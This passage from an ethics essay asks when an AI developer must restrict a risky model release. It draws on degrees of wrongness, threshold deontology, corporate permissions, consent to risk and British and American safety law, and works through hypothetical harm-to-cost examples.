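Blame is harder for Norcross to explain. He judges blaming someone by its results, as he would any other act. But he refuses to define wrong acts as acts that it would be useful to punish, because it might be useful to make a scapegoat of someone who has always done as much good as possible. The usefulness of punishment can also differ between two people who did the same thing for the same reasons. If two developers released equally dangerous models, Norcross could therefore support fining only the one whose fine would deter others. Many people would find that unfair, since they think a penalty should depend on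 what the developer did.

*Degrees and Demands*, an essay on Norcross's book, takes the middle position that moral reasons come in degrees but morality does make demands, which sometimes come in degrees too.

### Degrees of wrongness

Most people think murder is much worse than breaking a promise to have lunch, though some ancient Stoics thought all wrongs were equal. Hurka, in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, explains how some wrongs can be worse than others even if there is a sharp line between right and wrong. A person either is or isn't more than six feet tall, but someone who is six feet ten is further over that line than someone who is six feet one. In the same way, an act is either wrong or not, but some wrong acts are further past the line. More serious wrongs call for more guilt, blame and perhaps punishment.

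For duties to do good, Hurka measures seriousness by the gap between what a person should have done and what they did. Suppose someone ought to save ten people from drowning but saves only six, to avoid missing the start of a television show. The gap is four lives. If seriousness depended only on the strength of the duty to save ten, this failure would be as serious as saving nobody.

Permissions also reduce the gap. If people may put one unit of their own happiness ahead of five units for others, but someone puts it ahead of ten units, only the five units beyond the permitted amount count towards the wrong.

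Hurka notes that other philosophers, including Martin Peterson, prefer to call some acts "more right" than others. They use the phrase for acts that all fall short of being fully right, so Hurka thinks it means the same as "less seriously wrong". On either wording, releasing A would fall just short of being fully right.

### A cutoff without a jump

Hurka's gap makes it possible to answer the arbitrariness argument exactly. Let r be the harm-to-cost ratio and s(r) the seriousness of releasing the model without restriction:

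s(r) = 0 if r is below 2

s(r) = r − 2 if r is 2 or more

Release B has a seriousness of 0 and release A has a seriousness of 0.1. Seriousness does not jump at the cutoff ratio of 2, because two releases never differ in seriousness by more than their ratios do. The second premise of the argument is therefore false. The formula does have one odd result. At a ratio of exactly 2, the developer has a duty to restrict, but breaking it has no seriousness. This could be fixed by having the duty apply only at ratios above 2.

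A rule with a jump might instead give every breach a seriousness of at least 10:

| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-to-cost ratio | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Seriousness with a jump of 10 at the cutoff | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Seriousness as the excess over a ratio of 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Harm beyond twice the cost | $0.1bn | $0 | $10bn |

The last row of the table is a better measure of seriousness than the excess ratio, which treats A and C alike. Hurka rejects purely proportional measures because they would make giving a child one sweet instead of two worse than saving six lives instead of ten. Measured in dollars, C is a far more serious wrong than A, and seriousness still doesn't jump at the cutoff.

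A line with no jump still marks where wrongdoing begins, though Norcross could say that such a line serves no purpose. Restricting B would be better than releasing it, and an adviser who cares only about results has good reason to recommend restriction, but B's developer does no wrong by refusing. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, similarly sees no problem in deriving right and wrong from properties that come in degrees. He thinks the persuasion argument shows only that consequentialists do not care about permissibility.

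Even so, the seriousness of some wrongs may drop suddenly at the threshold. Suppose a surgeon may kill one innocent person only if that saves at least twenty others, but kills one to save nineteen. The surgeon is one life short, and Derek Parfit called such a killing only "slightly wrong". Hurka finds this hard to accept, and suggests that when someone breaks a duty such as the duty not to kill, the seriousness depends partly on the shortfall and partly on the full strength of the duty. Here the duty not to kill is as strong as the duty to save twenty people. If the two parts count equally, killing one to save five is as serious as failing to save 17.5 people, and killing one to save nineteen is as serious as failing to save 10.5. If the killing saves twenty, it is permissible and its seriousness drops to zero.

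Whether releasing A is only slightly wrong therefore depends on the kind of duty the developer has. If it is a duty to do good, the seriousness of releasing A is $0.1bn. If it is more like a duty not to harm people, and half the weight goes to the full $2.1bn of harm, the seriousness is $1.1bn, while the seriousness of releasing B stays at zero. Hurka admits that his mixed view is untidy and that he has no decisive argument against using the gap for every wrong.

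### Threshold deontology

The surgeon's rule belongs to a view called threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing or torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce better results. An absolute ban looks fanatical if breaking it once would save a city, so threshold deontologists allow breaking it when enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a simple version in which a single threshold applies to every ban. In a sliding-scale version, the threshold is higher for worse acts, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The entry adds that a person may also lose permission to favour their own interests at a threshold, which is close to what happens to a developer when the required ratio is reached.

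The well-known critique *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) discusses a case one life short of the threshold. If torturing an innocent person is permissible only to save at least a thousand people, and 999 are in danger, someone could apparently make the torture permissible by putting one more person in danger. A developer could exploit a cutoff in a similar way. If A's developer signed contracts that raised the cost of restriction from $1bn to $1.06bn, the ratio would fall to 1.98 and the duty would disappear. Removing the jump does not prevent this trick but makes it less rewarding, because the developer escapes only a slight wrong.

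Alexander also objects that thresholds are ad hoc, and that deontologists add them only to escape terrible counterexamples. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a book edited by Heidi Hurd, replies that this depends on how one understands deontology. Hurka uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's view, on which duties have different strengths and people must weigh them against each other. On this view, a threshold is just the point at which the duty to save lives becomes as strong as the duty not to kill.

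Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, would say that this only names the problem. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Most deontologists would forbid the murder if there were one hostage but might allow it if there were 400. Ellis asks where in between it becomes permissible, and finds that four tempting claims cannot all be true:

- There is a number of hostages at which the murder stops being wrong.
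- Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
- That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
- The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Some philosophers say that a wise person would use good judgement to find how many deaths would outweigh the wrongness of a murder. Ellis calls this a bluff, because judgement needs something to be based on. Murder is supposed to be wrong regardless of its results, so he doubts that anything could fix the number.

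That doubt has less force against the harm-to-cost ratio, since both sides measure gains and losses to people. A required ratio of 1 has an obvious rationale. Any higher ratio needs something like Scheffler's multiplier, and his argument did not settle how large that multiplier should be. Ellis's question about the threshold's location therefore also applies to a required ratio of 2.

### Unknown cutoffs, vague cutoffs and degrees of requirement

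People who doubt that there is an exact cutoff often say that the matter is "unclear" or "a question of degree". They may mean that nobody knows where the cutoff is, that the cutoff is vague, or that acts can be more or less required. These claims have different consequences for releases A and B.

**The cutoff is unknown.** There may be an exact required ratio that nobody has discovered. B's developer might then be doing wrong unknowingly, even if it knows the harm and cost to the dollar. Ellis compares this with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at an exact moment nobody can detect. He thinks that belief is false but sensible, because there could be facts about personhood that people do not understand. But he cannot see what further fact about the hostages would reveal that the cutoff was 27.

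A developer that accepts there is a cutoff, but doesn't know where it is, still has to decide whether to release its model. Hurka discusses a proposal that people should minimise the expected seriousness of the wrong they might do. Suppose B's developer thinks the required ratio is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. Releasing the model would exceed the limit by $0.4bn in one case and by nothing in the other, so its expected seriousness is $0.2bn. Restricting the model would not be wrong in either case, so the proposal favours restriction, and would do so even if the chance that release was wrong were tiny. Hurka reports a similar worry from Seth Lazar, who argues that the proposal gives the wrong results where people have permissions.

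**The cutoff is vague.** Many men are clearly bald and many clearly are not, but no exact number of hairs separates the two groups. Similarly, if the required ratio is vague between about 1.8 and 2.3, A and B are both borderline, and no fact makes one release wrong and the other permissible. This is a stronger claim than saying that we don't know the exact cutoff. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral demands points out, people may be unable to weigh two reasons exactly even if the reasons have exact weights.

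A vague threshold has no sharp line, but Ellis argues that its location is just as arbitrary. A critic can still ask why the borderline cases lie between 50 and 60 hostages and not between 7 and 20. People's shared judgements about colour settle the range in which red shades into orange. Ellis thinks moral agreement could not settle the range of a moral threshold in the same way, because it must be possible for a whole society to be wrong.

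If requirement comes in degrees, a developer can have more or less of a duty to restrict. Suppose the duty rises steadily from 0 at a ratio of 1 to 1 at a ratio of 3. Restricting A would then be required to degree 0.55 and restricting B to degree 0.45. Hurka would instead say that B's developer has no duty to restrict and that A's has a full duty, which it would be only slightly wrong to break. The graded duty avoids opposite verdicts on A and B, but someone still has to justify starting it at a ratio of 1 and completing it at 3. A developer with a duty of degree 0.55 could restrict the model partly, if that is possible, but otherwise it needs a further rule for turning degrees into a decision.

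Ellis's solution is to model moral requirements on law. Legislators know what speed limits are for, so they know roughly how high a limit should be. Within that range they can pick a number arbitrarily, because nothing further could make one number correct. A required ratio of 2 would be defensible in the same way if the purpose of restricting AI models supported a range of 1.5 to 3. Ellis only sketches this theory, and deontologists who accepted it would have to stop saying that murder is wrong simply because of the kind of act it is.

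## Limits on sacrifice applied to a company that puts others at risk

An AI developer that declines to restrict a model could borrow a defence from the debate about rescue:

1. Nobody has to protect other people at a cost that is too large for the good it does.
2. Restricting a release protects other people at a cost to the developer.
3. So a developer may refuse a restriction whose cost is too large for the harm it averts.

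The conclusion follows only if the limit on sacrifice applies to companies and to agents who create the danger themselves. Philosophers developed the limit for individuals who come across someone in trouble, but a developer builds the model and chooses when to release it. Also, most of the loss from restricting releases A, B and C falls on other people, so it is unclear how much of it counts as the developer's sacrifice.

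### Endangering people and failing to help them

A passer-by who ignores a drowning child leaves the child no worse off than if the passer-by had stayed at home, but a developer whose model helps criminals empty bank accounts leaves the account holders worse off than if it had never released the model. In *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, Barry and Øverland (2014) call the passer-by's duty "assistance-based", because it rests only on being able to help. Someone who pushed the child in, or negligently knocked her in, has a more demanding "contribution-based" duty.

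A developer can have a contribution-based duty even when criminals do the harm and it only supplies the tool. Negligence is enough for such a duty, and a developer that has tested its model may know what some customers will do with it. When an autonomous agent does the damage without any criminal directing it, the developer cannot attribute the harm to criminals. However, some safety work is assistance, and the ordinary limit on rescue applies to it. For example, a developer that uses an unreleased model to find flaws in hospitals' software is reducing a danger it did not create.

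Anyone who lets people favour themselves needs to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if you may let two strangers die to save yourself, and killing is no worse than letting die, you may also kill two strangers to save yourself, which even consequentialism forbids. If Scheffler's multiplier were 10 and there were no separate duty against harm, a company would be allowed to cause $2bn of damage to make $0.2bn.

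Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's own costs can ever weigh against a duty not to harm. One possible view is that they count in the same way as they do against duties to help. Since duties not to harm are stronger, the costs would seldom be decisive. For example, avoiding the loss of both legs might justify failing to save a life but not killing someone. The costs could still matter in borderline cases. Suppose killing an innocent person were permissible only if it saved at least 100 strangers. Saving 90 people might then be enough if the killer were one of them. The encyclopedia names nobody who defends this view, though it describes the view as consistent.

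Judith Jarvis Thomson, Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe hold that such costs never count. A large enough benefit to people in general might justify a harm, but it makes no difference whether some of that benefit goes to the person causing the harm. Kagan asks why a cost that excuses people from helping should count for nothing when the duty is not to harm. Frowe can answer him because she limits the duty to help in a different way, but someone who relies on a multiplier has more to explain.

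Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm let an agent's costs count against some duties not to harm. Suppose a man thrown off a cliff is about to crush you, and you can survive only by vaporising him with a ray gun. Many people think you may fire, even though he has done nothing wrong. Some also think you may divert a runaway trolley away from yourself and towards a bystander. But Quong and Kamm deny that you may throw a bystander in front of the trolley, because you would be using that person's death as a means of saving yourself. Kagan's question is even harder for them, because they must explain why costs count in some of these cases but not others.

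A risky release is more like diverting the trolley than throwing the bystander, because the developer foresees the harm but gains nothing from the harm itself. This is probably the most favorable comparison for the developer, but it is still a poor one. The person on the track would otherwise die and did not set the trolley going, whereas the developer would lose sales and its own product creates the danger.

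### Whether a company can have a permission

Scheffler based his multiplier on people's personal point of view. That basis does not apply to a company, which has goals but no life of its own to care about. Kamm and Lazar argue instead that people are ends in themselves and would be mere means to the general good if they always had to do whatever served it best. That argument does not fit a company either, since people set companies up as means to their own ends.

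Ownership is a more promising basis for limiting what a company must sacrifice, because the argument that people's bodies and time must really belong to them might extend to a company's property. But owning something does not normally include a right to endanger people with it. For example, the owner of a lorry with failing brakes must keep it off the road even if that ruins the week's business.

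A company might have duties without having permissions. In *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins allows that collectives as well as individuals can have a duty to help. It is much less clear that a collective can itself fare well or badly, apart from its members.

Staff and shareholders have lives and projects, so they are a better basis for permitting a company to refuse a sacrifice. The encyclopedia's account covers costs to the agent or to "someone close to him", such as a child, but a chief executive is not close to thousands of investors in that way. It is more plausible that each employee and investor is permitted to refuse their own loss and that the company acts on their behalf.

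Suppose the developer's $0.2bn loss from restricting A consists of $1,000 for each of 100,000 shareholders and $50,000 for each of 2,000 employees. Dividing the loss this way doesn't change the total under a fixed multiplier, but it changes it greatly under a rising ratio, because most of these sacrifices are small and call for a low ratio. Restricting C would cost the developer $20bn, but if two million investors shared the loss equally, each would lose $10,000. A rule that treated the $20bn as a single sacrifice would give the company more protection than any of its investors could claim.

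Shareholders also chose the investment and can spread their money across many companies. Under limited liability, they lose at most what they put in, whereas the people whose accounts are emptied never agreed to risk anything. Investors who fund a model before anyone knows whether it will be safe to release are gambling, like Bob with his Bugatti, and this weakens their claim to protection from the loss. Employees who lose their jobs have a better case, but the company could compensate them at the shareholders' expense.

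Directors' promise to look after the shareholders' money gives them a duty to the shareholders, but it cannot cancel their duty to outsiders. If it could, anyone could gain permission to endanger strangers by signing a contract to do so.

Developers also argue that if they lose their lead, a more careless rival will take it. This argument concerns harm to the public, not the developer's own sacrifice. It may lower the estimate of how much harm a restriction would avert, but it is no reason to multiply the developer's losses. A company's multiplier is therefore probably well below the 10 that Scheffler considered for a person, and may be no more than 1.

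### Counting the losses of users

Collins divides the costs of helping into *agent-relative* costs, which fall on whoever has the duty, and *recipient-relative* costs, which fall on the person helped. If a clumsy swimmer would give a drowning toddler a concussion during the rescue, the concussion is a recipient-relative cost. Both kinds help determine whether a rescue is too costly to be a duty.

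The benefits that users forgo are not agent-relative costs, because the developer does not bear them. They are recipient-relative costs only when the users are also the people whom the restriction protects. Suppose that $0.3bn of the $0.8bn that others forgo in release A would have gone to bank customers whose accounts the model puts at risk. That $0.3bn is a recipient-relative cost in Collins's sense. The other $0.5bn would have gone to people who were never in danger, and Collins deliberately leaves third parties out of this test. She argues that if duties to help come from the rights of the person in need, only that person is wronged when nobody helps.

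A developer deciding what to do all things considered cannot leave the $0.5bn out. It should weigh all $0.8bn against the harm, dollar for dollar, as it would weigh one stranger's interests against another's. Only its own loss can receive extra weight:

harm averted − benefits others forgo > M × developer's own loss

In release A, $2.1bn − $0.8bn leaves $1.3bn, which is 6.5 times the developer's own loss of $0.2bn.

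| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted less benefits others forgo | $1.3bn | $1.1bn | $130bn |
| Developer's own loss | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | $20bn |
| Ratio | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Must restrict if M = 5? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must restrict if M = 6? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must restrict if M = 10? | No | No | No |

A developer that applied a multiplier of 5 to the whole $1bn cost of restricting A would be counting its users' losses as its own sacrifice, and would conclude that it had no duty to restrict A unless the harm exceeded $5bn.

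The formula also shows where a required ratio of 2 might come from. Rearranged, it makes restriction obligatory when the harm-to-cost ratio exceeds

1 + (M − 1) × developer's share of the cost

When M = 6 and the developer bears a fifth of the cost, the required ratio is 2. With the same multiplier, the ratio rises to 3.5 if the developer bears half the cost and falls to 1 if it bears none. A single required ratio for all releases therefore cannot match a fixed multiplier unless developers always bear the same share.

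These results treat restricting the model as a way of helping people. If releasing it counts as harming them, the harm should have more weight. At M = 10, the costs of restricting A are $0.8bn + 10 × $0.2bn = $2.8bn. The developer must therefore restrict the model if each dollar of harm counts for more than about $1.33 of lost benefit, which requires the duty not to harm to be only about a third stronger than the duty to help. On the view of Thomson, Tadros and Frowe, the developer's loss gets no extra weight. The costs are then $1bn, and the developer must restrict the model even if the harm gets no extra weight either.

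Collins measures costs net of any gains, by comparing the outcome if the agent helps to the outcome if it does not. Suppose the developer's $0.2bn is lost sales, but delaying release A would also spare it $0.05bn in lawsuits. Its net loss is then $0.15bn and the ratio rises to about 8.7. The philosopher Vanessa Carbonell objects that gains in one part of life cannot always make up for losses in another, as when someone gains political freedom but loses their health. Collins accepts that this is true of a few losses, but avoided lawsuits can offset lost sales because both are money.

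Collins thinks the duty to help is weaker when another agent could do the same good at a lower cost. If banks could block the thefts for $0.05bn, a developer with only a duty to help could reasonably argue that the banks should act instead. A developer that had created the danger could not, just as a factory cannot excuse its pollution by showing that the town could filter the water more cheaply.

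Collins also rejects a fixed minimum chance of success for help to be required. A cutoff of 50 or 70 percent would be arbitrary, and it would excuse someone from firing a rocket that had a small chance of stopping an asteroid from killing everyone. On her view, the required chance falls as the stakes rise. A developer could therefore have a duty to try a restriction that will probably fail, if the harm is grave enough.

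### Risks to people who have not agreed

Weighing harms and benefits dollar for dollar lets a user's gain cancel a stranger's loss. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2024), in *Ethical risk for AI*, ask who decides to take a risk, who is exposed to it and who benefits. In one of their examples, a driverless taxi, the operator decides, the passengers get the ride and pedestrians share the danger. People exposed to a risk they have no say in may be dominated by those who decide.

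Contractualism is one moral theory in which this distribution matters. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post about charitable priorities, describes it as the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. Contractualists usually compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so a different distribution can change their conclusion even when the total stays the same.

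Suppose releasing A would give 2.1 million account holders an extra 10 percent chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of $1,000 each, while restricting it would cost 8 million users $100 each. The account holders have the stronger complaint. Now suppose instead that 210 million people face an extra 10 percent chance of losing $100, and that restriction would deny 100,000 patients a treatment worth $8,000 each. The totals are still $2.1bn and $0.8bn, but the patients have the stronger complaint. A required ratio based only on totals, whether fixed or rising, would give the same result in both cases, while a board that weighed each case could distinguish them.

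If the people at risk were informed users who accepted the danger, their consent would remove much of the problem. *Risks Not Assumed* (Chamberlain, 2026) argues against letting AI developers rely on "assumption of risk", a legal defence against claims by people who knowingly accepted a danger. The defence looks especially weak against a claim by someone who never used the model.

Developers cannot ask for consent from everyone a widely used model might harm. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses this problem, drawing on a 2006 paper by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit large projects. Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when people have no veto, because they cannot opt out.

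People accept some risks from strangers without being asked. Most of us accept the risks of traffic partly because we travel too, so we share the benefits and impose similar risks on others. That reasoning is much weaker for someone who gains little from an AI model and imposes no comparable risk on its developer.

Häggström's alternative is democratic consent from the population as a whole. He thinks this would require well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk was a central issue, and he sees neither at present. But voting would not fully solve Hansson's problem, because the losing minority still could not opt out. An American election also could not give consent for people in other countries.

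Häggström wrote his essay as OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5. He compares its chief executive, Sam Altman, to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, except that the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone, and that developers should have to show that the risk is small. He recognises that a model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but thinks the number of lives at stake makes the case for restraint stronger than in the taxi.

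The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more willing to take the risk. In 2023 he said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49 percent. Aaronson's figure is also a personal judgement, and his willingness to run a risk does not show that he may accept it for everyone else.

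*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises the prior question of whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence at all. Starting from the precautionary principle, it argues that general intelligence may be dangerous in itself, so giving AI systems human values might not be enough. *Against Coercion* (2026) agrees that a freeze would be the safest choice in the abstract, but only if it were permanent and universal. Meanwhile, political and military leaders fear that their adversaries will build it first.

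Häggström thinks a developer's belief that someone else will go ahead anyway may explain its reckless behaviour but does not excuse it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also questions whether a race is inevitable. A moratorium could be in a state's own interest if the losses from an uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would exceed the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. The paper cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is some evidence that the public has not consented to the development of superintelligence, but little evidence of what it thinks about a release like A, whose dangers are far smaller.

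### What a state may compel

A developer can have a duty that nobody may enforce. Barry and Øverland think that, with some possible exceptions, others may force a person to bear a cost only if that person already had a duty to bear it. Coercion also has a cost, so if Bill must bear up to 15 units of cost to save a drowning child, others may impose only 15 − *q*, where *q* is the cost of coercing him.

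In the case of Release A, if M = 5, the developer must bear at most $1.3bn ÷ 5, or $0.26bn, to avert a net $1.3bn of harm. The restriction costs it $0.2bn, so a state could enforce the duty if audits, legal fees and other compulsion costs added no more than $0.06bn. At M = 6, the maximum falls to about $0.217bn. If compulsion would cost the developer $0.05bn, it would still have a duty to restrict the model, but the state could not rightly force it to. Barry and Øverland would give little weight to costs that come only from resenting a duty one recognises, so a developer could not avoid enforcement by running up legal fees to fight a restriction it knew to be right.

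A person's past failures can raise the limit. Suppose Bill must bear up to 10 units of sacrifice to save the child and could save her for 1 unit by throwing her a float, but does nothing. Later the river is rougher, and saving her would require 15 units. One simple rule adds the 9-unit difference between his limit and the first rescue to the original 10, so he must now bear up to 19. Barry and Øverland find this rule too crude because it adds nothing if the first rescue would have required exactly 10 units, and it is too lenient on someone who would not even press a button to save a life.

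Even the simple rule has a large effect on a developer at M = 5. Suppose the developer could have prevented the danger by removing harmful material from its training data for $0.01bn, but chose not to. A delay would now cost it $0.4bn. At the outset, it could have refused a restriction that cost this much, because its limit was $0.26bn. The limit is now $0.26bn + $0.25bn, or $0.51bn, so it can no longer refuse the delay on that ground. The increase would be smaller, or might disappear, if the developer could not reasonably have known about the danger. Regulators may find that hard to judge, because the developer holds most of the evidence about what it knew.

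Sometimes several people have failed to help and others can force only one of them to act. Barry and Øverland think it may be permissible to make that person bear up to the total burden that all of them should have borne. They think the person could then seek compensation from the rest. A regulator that could reach only one of several negligent developers might use the same reasoning.

A state may also have grounds to act that do not depend on the developer's duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the right to life that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. On that argument, a state would have to protect people even if a company had no duty to do so at its own expense.

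Barry and Øverland accept that imposing a burden on someone who is not liable for it may be permissible if it does enough good. Compensating that person would then seem fair. At M = 10, the developer of A may refuse to restrict the model if its duty is only to help. The state could order the restriction and pay the developer $0.2bn, which would still leave other people $1.1bn better off, less the cost of enforcement. The developer's claim to payment is much weaker if the danger comes from its own model, because it would be asking for money to stop endangering people.

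## Cost ratios in safety law outside AI

Courts and regulators have long decided how much a company must spend to avoid hurting people. Their tests for barges, mines and chemical plants leave a company much less room to refuse than Scheffler's multiplier leaves a rescuer. Under the best-known American test, a company must take a precaution if it prevents more harm than it costs. The British test can require a precaution even when it costs several times the harm it prevents.

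### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a barge's owner shared the blame for its sinking. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. A tug's crew had mishandled its mooring lines, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

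Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

Dividing both sides by B shows that the Hand formula is a threshold standard, which requires the precaution when P × L ÷ B is greater than 1 but not when it is exactly 1. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic.

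Supporters of the formula, such as the judge and economist Richard Posner, compare the cost of each extra precaution with the harm it would remove. Suppose an unattended barge has a 2 percent chance of a $50,000 loss in a given week, which is an expected loss of $1,000. If having an attendant aboard cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, it averts $750 of expected loss. Paying an attendant $800 for that week would therefore be too much, even though $800 is less than the total expected loss.

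Releases A, B and C all have harm-to-cost ratios above 1, so the formula would require restricting all three, including B, which would not be restricted at a required ratio of 2. The penalty is fairly weak, however. A negligent owner has to pay damages if an accident happens, but nobody stops the barge from sailing. A developer could likewise release its model and plan to compensate the victims, but it could not compensate them fully if the damage were more than the company is worth. In practice, American judges usually ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, without using the formula.

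### Edwards and gross disproportion

Two years after Hand's judgment, the English Court of Appeal adopted a stricter test. *Edwards v National Coal Board* concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Board, which ran Britain's coal mines, had a duty to make such roads secure so far as was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. The miner's widow won her appeal.

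The same phrase, "reasonably practicable", is central to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces in Britain. Risk specialists describe the duty as keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's guide for its staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, explains that, unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the test presumes that the company will take a precaution unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

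The duty also applies before anyone gets hurt. HSE cites a 1993 case in which the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the 1974 Act means the possibility of danger. An inspector can therefore act against a company that has never had an accident, whereas courts apply the Hand formula only after someone has suffered a loss and sued.

### How large the disproportion must be

The courts have never said how many times larger than the benefit a cost must be before it is "grossly" disproportionate. HSE has no formula either and tells its inspectors to judge each case, but it reports some rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. For risks to workers, a company may have to spend up to 3 times the value of the benefit. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. HSE's inspectors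 of other hazardous installations use similar figures.

The factor is therefore meant to grow with the risk. HSE bases this on a remark by Lord Justice Tucker in Edwards, who said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE admits that no court has ruled on the question.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At HSE's 2003 values, which put a death at £1,336,800 and a slight injury at £300, this harm would total about £37.1m. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the expected harm is about £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to 10 times the expected harm, or about £93,000, to remove the danger. It would have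 to justify using a smaller factor.

HSE also favours safety in how it discounts future costs and benefits. It uses a rate of at least 3.5 percent a year for costs but no more than 1.5 percent for health and safety benefits, because it expects people to value their safety more as they get richer. At 3.5 and 1.5 percent, a £1m cost 25 years from now is worth about £423,000 today, while a £1m safety benefit at the same date is worth about £689,000. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore about 1.6 before anyone applies a disproportion factor.

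All these figures are fairly old. HSE published its guidelines for inspectors in 2001, and by June 2025 it was reviewing them and had archived the earlier versions.

### A required ratio below 1

British law reverses the moral permission to refuse. With a multiplier of 3, Scheffler's rescuer must help only if

benefit > 3 × cost

With a disproportion factor of 3, a British company must take the precaution unless

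cost > 3 × benefit

The rescuer must take a precaution only if its benefit is at least three times its cost, while the company must take one if the benefit is at least a third of the cost. When the benefit equals the cost, only the company has to take the precaution.

| Test, applied to the whole cost | Required ratio | Restrict A? | Restrict B? | Restrict C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffler's permission, M = 10 | 10 | No | No | No |
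| The threshold used in earlier examples | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hand formula | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | 1/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | 1/10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At a factor of 3, the developer of A would have to restrict the model unless doing so cost more than $6.3bn, which is over six times the actual cost. The limit would be $5.7bn for B and $630bn for C.

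The British test and the Hand formula give the same result for each of the releases, but they can give different results for a partial restriction. In the earlier example of a three-month delay to release A, the last two months had a ratio of only about 0.86. Under the Hand formula, the developer could release the model after one month, while under the British test with a factor of 3, it would have to wait the full three. HSE tells inspectors that if several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

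The British factor also has the opposite effect from a rising ratio, which makes larger sacrifices easier to refuse. HSE sets a higher factor when the danger is greater. C threatens a hundred times as much harm as A, so its developer would probably face a higher factor and find it harder to refuse. HSE also ignores a company's ability to pay, because it wants the same standard for every firm.

### Which costs count

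The table applies the British factors to the whole cost of each restriction, but HSE's checklist counts only the company's costs, not the public's. On that basis, the cost of restricting A is the developer's $0.2bn, and the ratio is 10.5.

Leaving out other people's losses is reasonable for a machine guard, which costs the factory money and takes little from anyone else, but for AI it could lead to serious errors. If restricting A deprived other people of $20bn of benefits instead of $0.8bn, the British ratio would still be 10.5, although the restriction would do nearly ten times as much damage as it averted. Anyone who applies the test to AI needs to add the benefits that other people forgo. There is no obvious reason to discount those losses by a factor of 3 or 10, because the factor exists to make companies spend their own money.

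HSE counts dangers that a precaution shifts onto other people. If fans blow toxic fumes out of a workshop and into the street, HSE subtracts the public's added risk from the workers' gain. Similarly, if restricting a model stopped some attacks but let through others that defenders could have used the model to block, HSE would probably subtract the harm caused by the second group from the harm averted.

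When a company counts its own losses, HSE does not let it treat postponed production as lost production. If an oil platform shuts down for safety work, the oil stays in the field, and the operator may count little more than the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs. If the developer of A received all of its $0.2bn three months late, the loss at 4 percent annual interest would be about $2m. But AI models go out of date quickly, and customers may switch to a rival in the meantime, so much of the income from a delayed model would probably be lost.

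Most of HSE's examples are precautions that leave the business running. HSE says it could not reject a design if a company had no other way to achieve "the very essence" of its business, and would then ask how to make that design safer. It expects such cases to be rare, but a developer ordered not to deploy a model at all might argue that its case was one of them.

### Arguments for and against the bias

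One argument for gross disproportion is that risk estimates are unreliable and mistakes about large risks can kill many people. HSE says that some inputs to a cost-benefit analysis may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If a company's calculated ratio of costs to benefits exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that, HSE does not find it a convincing reason to omit the precaution.

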